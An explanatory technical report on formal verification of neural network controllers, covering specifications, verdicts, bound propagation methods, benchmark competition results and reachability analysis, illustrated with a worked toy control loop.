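# Formal verification of neural network controllers with human review of what the tools leave unproved

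## The control loop, the specification and the possible verdicts

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes measurements from a machine and computes the machine's next control action, such as how hard a car should brake or how much torque a motor should apply. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules, often using examples from an existing controller or reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is usually called a policy. Formal verification attempts to prove that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement in every case that a model of the system covers. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, while testing checks only those that someone thought of or drew at random, but the proof applies only to the model and to the requirement as written.

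Such proofs exist for neural network controllers, but the tools that search for them often return no answer. Someone then has to decide what to do about the part left unproved.

### The loop

The plant is the physical system under control, which engineers describe by equations or by a learned model. Controller and plant act on each other repeatedly, and together they form a closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define it by two equations. With x(k) for the plant's state at step k, N for the network and P for the plant, they amount to

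u(k) = N(x(k)) and x(k+1) = P(x(k), u(k)).

The action depends on the state and the next state depends on the action, so a small error at one step affects every later step.

A digital controller computes at intervals, although the plant it controls moves continuously. A sampler reads the state every T seconds, the network computes an action, and a zero-order hold keeps that action constant until the next one arrives. Some models add a delay. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives the network a whole period for its calculation, so the command computed from the measurement at time jT acts only from (j+1)T to (j+2)T. Its example is an aircraft collision avoidance system with T equal to one second, so the command in force is always based on data between one and two seconds old.

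Details like these can change the verdict. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among tools that verify closed loops, three tools modelled an inverted pendulum with the controller's output held constant between samples and proved the controller correct. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously, and the same controller fails when modelled that way (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

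*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, distinguishes the state x from the measurement y, which is all that a real controller receives. In the simpler benchmarks x and y are the same, but they differ when the system involves cameras or memory, and the proofs then get much harder.

A loop with a single state variable is simple enough to calculate by hand. The plant adds the action to the state, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The network computes u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The specification requires |x| ≤ 1 at every step, from any start in [−1, 1]. For positive x, only the first ReLU is active, and u = −0.5x. For negative x, only the second is active, and u = 0.5 · (−x), which is also −0.5x. Each step halves the state in both cases, which proves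 that the specification holds. For example, a start at 0.8 leads to 0.4 and then 0.2, and a start at −1 leads to −0.5. This report will reuse the loop for worked examples of verification methods.

### Specifications

A specification is a requirement written in mathematics or logic, together with the initial states and disturbances it covers. Without limits on the initial states, no controller could satisfy "the car keeps its distance", because none can help a car that starts at full speed a metre behind another.

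A safety specification requires that the loop never enter a given set of bad states. One of the competition's benchmarks is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, and all four of its state variables must stay within [−2, 2] for 20 seconds. A reach specification requires that the loop reach a given set of goal states. For example, a simple model of a car starts near the point (9.5, −4.5) and must arrive in a small box around the origin within 10 seconds, under a disturbance of at most 0.0001 on its acceleration. A reach-avoid specification combines the two, requiring that systems "reach their goal states while avoiding undesirable regions" (*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, 2021). In the competition's version, a robot must stay out of a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal region at the end of that time.

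Stability is a requirement with no time limit. An equilibrium is a state the loop stays in once it reaches it, and it is asymptotically stable if every run that starts close enough stays close and converges to it. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the last condition as V(g(x)) < V(x), where g is one step of the whole loop. In the toy loop, V(x) = x² works because each step halves x and so divides V by four. A function like V, whose checked properties imply stability or safety, is called a certificate.

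Many published proofs cover only a single decision of the network, which is weaker than any of these. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a family of aircraft collision avoidance networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives one of its properties as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs: if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the own aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow, then the network's score for doing nothing must be below 1,500 (the network chooses the action with the lowest score). Proving this does not establish that the two aircraft miss each other. Fink and colleagues call such properties static and contrast them with temporal ones, which concern whole sequences of states. Static properties can be verified by analysing the network alone, while temporal ones require analysing the plant as well.

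### Verified, falsified, unknown

The reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can enter from the initial set within a given time. Tools can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this larger set contains no bad states, the loop cannot enter one within that time.

A tool is sound if it never reports "verified" when the specification can be violated in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "verified" or "falsified". In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), an algorithm that predicts whether a property is true is sound if it is right whenever it predicts "true", and complete if it predicts "true" for every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Users want a sound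 tool that answers "unknown" as rarely as possible. Methods that push over-approximated sets through a network layer by layer generally give up completeness for speed.

A tool returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool has a proof, valid for the model and specification it was given. "Falsified" means that it has a counterexample, which is an initial state (with disturbances, if the specification allows any) from which the loop breaks the requirement. If the toy specification required |x| ≤ 0.4 after one step, the initial state x = 1 would be a counterexample, because it leads to 0.5. Counterexamples found by simulation need checking, because simulations are not sound. CORA, one of the competition's tools, first simulates random runs, then uses reachability analysis to recompute any run that breaks the specification.

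"Unknown" is the verdict that people most easily misread. It means that the tool could not determine whether the controller is safe. In the toy loop, even a safe controller can receive this verdict. Suppose a tool records that x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], but not that the two depend on each other. Adding the ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, which extends beyond the permitted interval. The tool therefore cannot report "verified", and it cannot report "falsified" because no real run reaches 1.5. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, describes the same situation as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

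Loose bounds are only one cause of an unknown verdict. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports on general software verifiers run on neural network code with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts were timeouts. Almost a third came in the first seconds, which the paper attributes to verifiers rejecting the instance. None of these causes is a defect in the network. The clearest case in the 2026 competition is a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for lack of precision, while CORA proved the same controller correct in about 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in just under an hour. An unknown verdict is not evidence of safety either. It leaves an open goal, a statement needed for the proof that the tools have neither proved nor refuted within their resource limits.

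### States, programs and weights

Some unknowns will remain however much the tools improve. The argument for this uses state-transition systems, each of which consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. In the toy loop, the states are the real numbers, the initial states are the interval [−1, 1], and x′ follows x exactly when x′ = 0.5x. The definition uses a relation because a state may have several successors. In the competition's vertical collision avoidance benchmark, for example, a pilot who receives an advisory may often choose among three accelerations, each of which leads to a different next state. When a system is too large to analyse, one can look for an abstraction, a simpler model that includes all behaviours of the original, so that a safety proof for the abstraction also holds for the original.

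A program can also be described as a control loop. Schilling and Zimmermann use the two-counter machine, a simple program whose numbered lines can only add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Its state is a triple consisting of the current line and the two counters. For any such machine, they build a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that turns each triple into its successor. The plant copies the network's output into the state. The loop reaches the set "last line" exactly when the machine stops. Since no algorithm can tell for every two-counter machine whether it ever stops, no tool can be sound and complete for all such loops over unlimited time. Individual controllers can still be verified, as the toy loop shows.

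The construction is also instructive because it is so unlike a trained network. Its designers know which number is the line and which neurons carry out the jump. Ordinary program verification relies on this kind of knowledge, because the purpose of each variable, branch and loop suggests which lemmas to prove. Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct in 1949 by splitting it into single instructions, proving a lemma for each and joining the lemmas together, and Albarghouthi notes that program proofs still follow that style. In a loop that multiplies a variable f by 1, 2, 3 and so on, with i as the counter, the programmer knows that f equals i! after every pass, so the checker only needs to confirm that one pass preserves this fact. Inside a branch guarded by "if i > 0", the prover may assume that i is positive.

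Nobody assigned such purposes to the parts of a trained network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation". A verifier has the exact weights, but no comment explains what a given neuron is for, and the neuron may well have no purpose that could be put in a sentence. Each ReLU acts as a branch, since it is either on or off, but 100 of them allow up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and nobody chose the cases to be meaningful. A feedforward network contains no loop, which makes a single pass easier to analyse than a general program. For ReLU networks and linear conditions on inputs and outputs, the question is always decidable, but it is NP-complete, and the known algorithms can take exponential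 time in the worst case. Connecting the network to the plant brings back a loop, and no programmer has supplied a lemma for it.

### The cruise control benchmark

The competition's adaptive cruise control benchmark is small enough to state in full. A network drives a car, the ego car, behind a lead car that suddenly brakes. For each car, with position x, speed v, acceleration a and commanded acceleration c, the plant model is

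dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

The last equation makes the real acceleration lag behind the command and adds a little air drag.

| At time 0 | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Command from then on | −2 | the network's output |

The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Its output is the ego car's commanded acceleration, updated every 0.1 seconds. The specification requires the distance to stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed for 5 seconds, or 50 control periods.

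At the start, the distance is between 79 and 100 and the required distance is between 52 and 52.28, so the ego car has at least 26.7 to spare. Sasaki and colleagues introduce the task as checking "whether there is a collision", but the formula is much stricter, since two cars 45 apart at speed 30 already violate it. It is lenient in another respect, because a "verified" verdict covers only the 5 seconds and does not apply to a lead car that brakes harder. By a rough calculation, the lead car is still travelling at about 23 when the 5 seconds end.

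### Where people enter

Writing the specification, which includes choosing those 5 seconds, is the first step that involves a person. Some researchers, including Albarghouthi, think it is harder than verification itself. According to Fink and colleagues, standards for machine learning in safety-critical systems divide the work among three people. A functional safety engineer derives a high-level requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete condition such as a temperature bound, and an expert in formal methods encodes that condition for a tool. The three come from different fields and often misunderstand each other, so they usually need several iterations. The encoding can also be hard to check by eye. Cordeiro and colleagues show a one-line robustness property that takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard input language of network verifiers.

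Choosing the model is also a human decision. In the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, some tools cannot handle every acceleration the pilot might choose, so the organisers let those tools assume a fixed choice. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA verifies the system if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and falsifies it if the pilot always picks the worst. Both verdicts are correct under their own assumptions, and which one matters depends on how one expects pilots to behave.

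A person must decide how to handle each open goal, and can allow more computing time, supply a lemma, or narrow the claim. For example, JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe from a smaller initial set, with a hundredth of the original width in each of six dimensions and therefore a trillionth of the volume. Whoever will fly the quadrotor has to judge whether such a small set is useful. Another option is a runtime monitor, a program that checks a condition during operation and triggers a fallback when the condition fails. The monitor may check that each action lies within a control envelope, which is the set of actions proved safe in each state, regardless of which controller chooses among them.

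Finally, someone has to accept the result. Human review here means that a person examines a specification, a model, an open goal or a proof result and records a decision. A reviewer of results has to read more than the verdict. For example, the competition report's table marks CORA's result for balancing a pole on a cart as verified, with an asterisk, and the text explains that the proof covers an initial set with only 40 per cent of the specified width in each dimension. Reviewers may also find little official guidance. According to Fink and colleagues, IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks in safety instrumented systems.

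## Bounding what the network can output

At every control step, a closed-loop proof must bound the outputs that a single pass through the network can produce when the inputs lie anywhere in a given box. A box is a range for each input, such as a distance between 79 and 100 together with a speed between 30 and 30.2. It is usually enough to show that some quantity F, computed from the inputs and outputs, is positive everywhere in the box, so verifiers rarely need the exact set of outputs. Li and colleagues use this positivity condition to state problems for the verifier α,β-CROWN.

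The toy network has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). One step of the loop is

u = −0.5h1 + 0.5h2, x′ = x + u.

The specification |x′| ≤ 1 amounts to two conditions, 1 − x′ ≥ 0 and 1 + x′ ≥ 0, for every x in [−1, 1]. Both involve x as well as u, so a range for the network's output alone is not enough to verify them. Treating the network and the plant as one function from x to x′ solves this. Some benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks, do the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one about steering aircraft along a taxiway, in which an extra connection carries the network's inputs through to its output. Another combines the plant's dynamics, the controller and the safety constraints in a single network file.

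### Exact answers by splitting cases

A ReLU with input z and output h is linear on each side of zero, with h = z when z ≥ 0 and h = 0 when z ≤ 0. Once the side of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear, and finding its largest output over a box is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The toy network has four possible combinations of sides.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | Next state x′ |
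|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x − 0.5x = 0.5x, from 0 to 0.5 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | x + 0.5(−x) = 0.5x, from −0.5 to 0 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |

Together they give the exact answer, [−0.5, 0.5]. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, about 10^90, so a practical method has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Satisfiability solvers check a specification by searching for a counterexample. They use a true-or-false variable for which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on, and look for an input in the box, a side for each ReLU and an output that together violate the specification. If none exists, the specification holds. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, uses conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind modern solvers for propositional logic. It fixes the sides of a few ReLUs and checks whether a violation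 is still possible. If not, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible and skips every later case containing that combination.

Mixed-integer programming gives the cases to an optimiser that handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that z lies between a low value L and a high value H, with L < 0 < H. With one extra variable d that must be 0 or 1, the equation h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to four inequalities:

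h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ H·d, h ≤ z − L(1 − d).

If d = 1, the constraints h ≥ z and h ≤ z give h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If d = 0, the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0 give h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The encoding is exact, but Everett (2021) wrote in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that solving times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

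A better encoding would not remove the difficulty in general, because deciding whether some input in the box violates the specification is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one linear program can confirm a violation, given the side of each ReLU. It is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". No known algorithm solves 3-SAT quickly in every case.

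One hidden layer is enough to turn a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b).

When its inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1) and 0 otherwise. Let the network's first output y1 be 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so that y1 reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 have no logical meaning, so a second output, y2, is used to exclude them. For each variable a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. Let y2 be the sum of these terms. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. A verifier that always finished quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

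NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and many instances are far easier. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools decided all of them in 2026. A trained controller may be easier or harder to verify than these networks, and its size alone is not enough to predict which.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

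In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, the verifier that produced the field's first well-known benchmark. The name combines ReLU and simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex starts from the linear constraints and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Many ReLUs never need splitting, so Reluplex avoids checking most of the 2^300 cases.

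Its test problem was ACAS Xu, the family of 45 collision avoidance networks. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, about 13,000 parameters, and one output for each of five advisories. All ten properties are about a single decision. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for 186 instances in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

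The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 instances, verifying 139 properties and falsifying 47. On the first 45 instances, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each, not counting its start-up time. Checks on a network of this size used to take days. Part of the speedup is due to hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor. Developers also choose their tools' settings and have had years to adjust them to these particular networks.

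### Interval bounds

The strongest tools in the competition start with over-approximations that are quick to compute, and split into cases only where these are inconclusive.

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range for each neuron through the network. For a weighted sum, the smallest value comes from taking the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The largest value comes from the opposite choices. A ReLU turns the range [L, H] into [max(0, L), max(0, H)]. In the toy loop this gives:

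| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] |
| −x | [−1, 1] |
| h1 = ReLU(x) | [0, 1] |
| h2 = ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] |
| u = −0.5h1 + 0.5h2 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| x′ = x + u | [−1.5, 1.5] |

The range for u is exact in this case, so a better analysis of the network alone would not help. As before, the bound on x′ becomes too loose in the last line, which treats u as independent of x, so |x′| ≤ 1 remains unproved.

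### Linear relaxation and its adjustable slope

The remedy is to keep each bound as a linear function of x for as long as possible. Sums cause no difficulty because they are already linear. Each ReLU needs one straight line below it and one above it. If L < 0 < H, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ H(z − L)/(H − L), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (L, 0) and (H, H). It is also the upper bound on h in the mixed-integer encoding if d may take any value between 0 and 1. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen. If L ≥ 0 the ReLU equals z, and if H ≤ 0 it equals zero. In either case the neuron is called stable and needs no approximation.

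CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies these lines from the output back to the input. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the inputs remain.

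In the toy loop both ReLUs have L = −1 and H = 1. Their lines are

αx ≤ h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and −αx ≤ h2 ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

The next state is x′ = x − 0.5h1 + 0.5h2. For the upper bound, h1 has a negative weight and takes its lower line, while h2 takes its upper line:

x′ ≤ x − 0.5(αx) + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5)

x′ ≤ x − 0.5αx − 0.25x + 0.25

x′ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

For the lower bound, the choices are reversed:

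x′ ≥ x − 0.5(0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5(−αx)

x′ ≥ x − 0.25x − 0.25 − 0.5αx

x′ ≥ (0.75 − 0.5α)x − 0.25.

The factor in front of x is positive for every permitted α, so the upper bound is largest at x = 1 and the lower bound is smallest at x = −1:

−1 + 0.5α ≤ x′ ≤ 1 − 0.5α.

With slope 0, the upper line is 0.75x + 0.25, which is at most 1, and the lower line is 0.75x − 0.25, which is at least −1. The next state therefore lies in [−1, 1], and the specification holds with no margin. With slope 1, the lines are 0.25x + 0.25 and 0.25x − 0.25, which give the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5]. Both proofs succeed where intervals failed because the x in the plant and the x inside the network stay in one formula, where they partly cancel.

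Slope 0 is sometimes better than slope 1. For example, suppose we want a lower bound for ReLU(x) itself on [−1, 1]. The minimum of the line αx is −α, so slope 0 gives the exact answer, 0, while slope 1 gives −1. The best slope depends on the rest of the formula, and a real network needs a slope for every unstable neuron. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to an algorithm that adjusts all these slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time and the result will still be sound, apart from rounding errors.

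Li and colleagues say that one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The formulas also require L and H for every hidden neuron, and the simplest way to get tight values is to run the same procedure with that neuron as the output.

Controllers act on plants with more than ReLUs in them, but any operation with a line below and a line above fits the method. For a sine, the lines are tangents and chords of the curve. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ c, the factors x − a and y − c are both non-negative, and multiplying them out gives the lower bound

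xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

Upper bounds on x and y give similar inequalities.

### Branch and bound

A relaxation gets looser as the box gets larger. At z = 0 the ReLU's upper line is too high by −LH/(H − L), which is 0.5 for a neuron ranging over [−1, 1] but only 0.05 for one ranging over [−0.1, 0.1]. Cutting the box into pieces and bounding each one separately can therefore improve an inconclusive bound. The branch and bound algorithm does this by keeping a list of boxes, removing each one whose bound proves the condition, and cutting the others in two. The property is proved once the list is empty.

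The choice of bound matters a lot if the toy loop must meet a stricter requirement, |x′| ≤ 0.6. Linear relaxation with slope 0 gives [−1, 1], which is inconclusive. After a cut at x = 0, both neurons are stable on each half. On [0, 1] the first is always on and the second always off, so x′ = 0.5x exactly, and the other half is symmetric. Linear relaxation therefore completes the proof with two boxes, while interval bounds with repeated halving need eight. If the requirement is |x′| ≤ 0.5, linear relaxation still needs only two boxes, but interval bounds can never prove it, because their upper limit on any box [a, 1] is 1 − 0.5a, which exceeds 0.5 for every a below 1.

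Everett describes this as a choice between using computing time to get tighter bounds for each box and using it to process more boxes. Semidefinite programming and joint relaxations of several neurons give tighter bounds than CROWN but need more computation for each box. Linear bounds need so little computation that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Which input range to cut also matters. α,β-CROWN can pick the input i with the largest |a_i|(H_i − L_i), where a_i is the input's coefficient in the linear bound and [L_i, H_i] is its range. Unlike always cutting the longest range, this avoids cutting a long range that hardly affects the bound.

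Cutting input ranges works for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, and halving each range once produces 32 boxes. Halving each range for a small colour image with 3,072 input values would produce 2^3072 boxes. For such networks, tools split on a neuron instead, adding the condition z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the method that includes these conditions in the bound computation. Splitting on neurons is complete for ReLU networks if the tool solves the linear problem in each branch exactly, because no unstable neuron remains after finitely many splits. The number of branches can still double with every split.

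In practice, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, then tries a single round of bounds, and finally starts branch and bound. If time runs out during the last stage, it returns "unknown".

The competition results give some indication of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, performs only the first two stages, using CROWN-type bounds, and does no splitting. It verified 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, but 120 of 121 on a malware classification benchmark, so a single round of bounds is nearly enough for some networks.

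### What the tools handle in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on making each split more effective. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the α,β-CROWN team's description of Clip-and-Verify, its main addition that year. The method discards the parts of a box that the existing bounds already rule out, and tightens the bounds of the hidden neurons. In the toy loop with the limit 0.6, choosing slope 0 gives the upper line 0.75x + 0.25, which exceeds 0.6 only for x above about 0.467. Only the inputs from there to 1 still need checking. Both neurons are stable on that range, so the proof succeeds without a split. The team itself reports that the method cuts problem size and total running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions, a type of problem on which it does well.

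In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with the AI coding assistant Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108. The overall rate hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
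| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

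The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is more than a thousand times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances. Some of those instances let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The transformers contain operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers removed every instance that simple bounds could prove. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer instances as verified. That result calls for caution because the designers also removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could get a full score undetected.

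A wider network can be harder to verify even when its accuracy is almost the same. While preparing another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 image classification properties. The tool timed out on 6.6 per cent of runs for one network with 84 per cent accuracy, and on 14.3 per cent for a wider version with 85 per cent accuracy.

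The control benchmarks in the table are small, and although they look solved, most tools do much worse on some of them. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck verified anything on the quadrotor benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which removes the sines and cosines. A proof about the imitation covers the real equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

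A new benchmark for adaptive cruise control with non-linear dynamics has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN reported 34 as verified and the other 16 as falsified. PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples, so each must have contradicted α,β-CROWN on at least one instance. The rules permit this when a counterexample holds only within a small rounding tolerance.

### Why one safe decision is not enough

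A proof about a single decision can be correct even if the closed loop is unsafe. Suppose the toy network's weights were five times larger, so that u = −2.5x. A verifier could prove the sensible-looking property that the action always has the opposite sign to x, which means the controller always pushes towards the origin. But it pushes too hard. The next state is x′ = x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so a start at 0.8 leads to −1.2, which breaks |x| ≤ 1 after one step, and then to 1.8. The proof does not rule this out because the property leaves out the plant's dynamics.

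The ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation. The property about a distant intruder does not even determine the advisory, since another action may score lower than doing nothing.

Including the plant helps, but a result about x′ covers only one step from one box. In the toy loop, the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5], inside the original box, so the same result applies at every later step. In the cruise control example, the lead car brakes and its speed soon leaves its starting range, so a proof for the initial box does not cover the decisions that follow. The verifier has to start again from an over-approximation of the states the cars may have reached. Everett points out that the looseness compounds, because the outputs of one step determine the inputs of the next. In the toy loop, interval bounds turn [−1, 1] into [−1.5, 1.5] and then into [−2.25, 2.25], while the true set of states halves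 each time.

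## Computing every state the loop can reach

Reachability analysis extends the one-step bound to a whole period of operation. It starts from a set that contains every initial state and computes, one control period at a time, a set that contains every possible next state. On the cruise control benchmark, a tool proceeds roughly like this:

1. It encloses the initial states, here in a box over six variables (the position, speed and acceleration of each car).
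2. It works out which inputs the network can receive from that set, and bounds the commanded acceleration.
3. It carries the set through the plant's equations for 0.1 seconds, allowing any command within the bounds.
4. It checks that every state in the result keeps the required distance.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the new set, and stops after 50 rounds.

If one set in this chain contains every state the loop can be in, so does the next, and by induction the whole chain is sound. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-part test for a reach-avoid specification. The computed set must share no state with the unsafe set at any step, and must lie entirely inside the goal set at the final step. If the test fails and the tool finds no real run that breaks the requirement, the verdict is "unknown".

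### How the error accumulates

Bounding the action separately from the state includes combinations that never occur, such as an output of +0.5 at x = 1 in the toy loop. Everett and colleagues call this approach excessively conservative because, outside of contrived examples, a controller does not apply both of its extremes in every state.

In the toy loop, the interval radius grows by half at each step while the true radius halves, so the bound is too wide by a factor of 3 after one step and by a factor of 3^5 = 243 after five. With linear relaxation, the result depends on the slope α:

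| Step | Intervals | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | True radius (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

With slope 0, the radius stays at 1, so a tool can never prove that the state gets close to zero. With slope 0.5, it can prove |x| ≤ 0.25 after five steps.

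With several state variables, the analysis loses information in another way, even if the bound on the network is perfect. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. The true set turns without growing, but a tool that stores sets as upright boxes has to draw a new box around the turned one, and the new box is wider by a factor of about 1.41. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, and the computed box is 16 times too wide in each direction. An upright box can't represent the dependence between the two variables, so better methods use sets that can.

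### Taylor models

A Taylor model encloses a quantity by a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The cart-and-spring benchmark, for example, has the sine of an angle z in its equations. If z lies in [−0.5, 0.5], then

sin z = z − z³/6 + e, with |e| ≤ 0.5⁵/120 ≈ 0.00026.

The advantage shows when z appears again, as in sin z − z. With intervals, subtracting a range of ±0.5 from a range of ±0.48 gives ±0.98. In the Taylor model, the two z terms cancel, leaving −z³/6 + e, which lies within ±0.0211. The exact range is ±0.0206.

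For a plant that moves continuously, the polynomial has time as one of its variables, so a single Taylor model covers every instant of a short interval. Covering every instant matters because a loop can be safe at each sampling instant and still enter the unsafe set in between. A chain of such sets is called a flowpipe. The tool also has to connect the plant to the network, whose output stays constant between samples. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a common arrangement, which bounds the controller with CROWN, adds the action u to the state as an extra variable with du/dt = 0, computes the flowpipe until the next sample, and then bounds the controller again. The toy plant is the simplest case. If dx/dt = u for one second, then x(t) = x + tu, which is the familiar x + u at t = 1.

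The weak point is the error interval, which does not include information about where the error came from and so grows in the same way as the interval column of the table. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that computed bounds for the network and passed them to a separate plant analyser often had large over-approximation errors. Later versions of the tool Verisig added techniques to keep the error interval small, such as shrink wrapping, which moves part of the interval into the polynomial.

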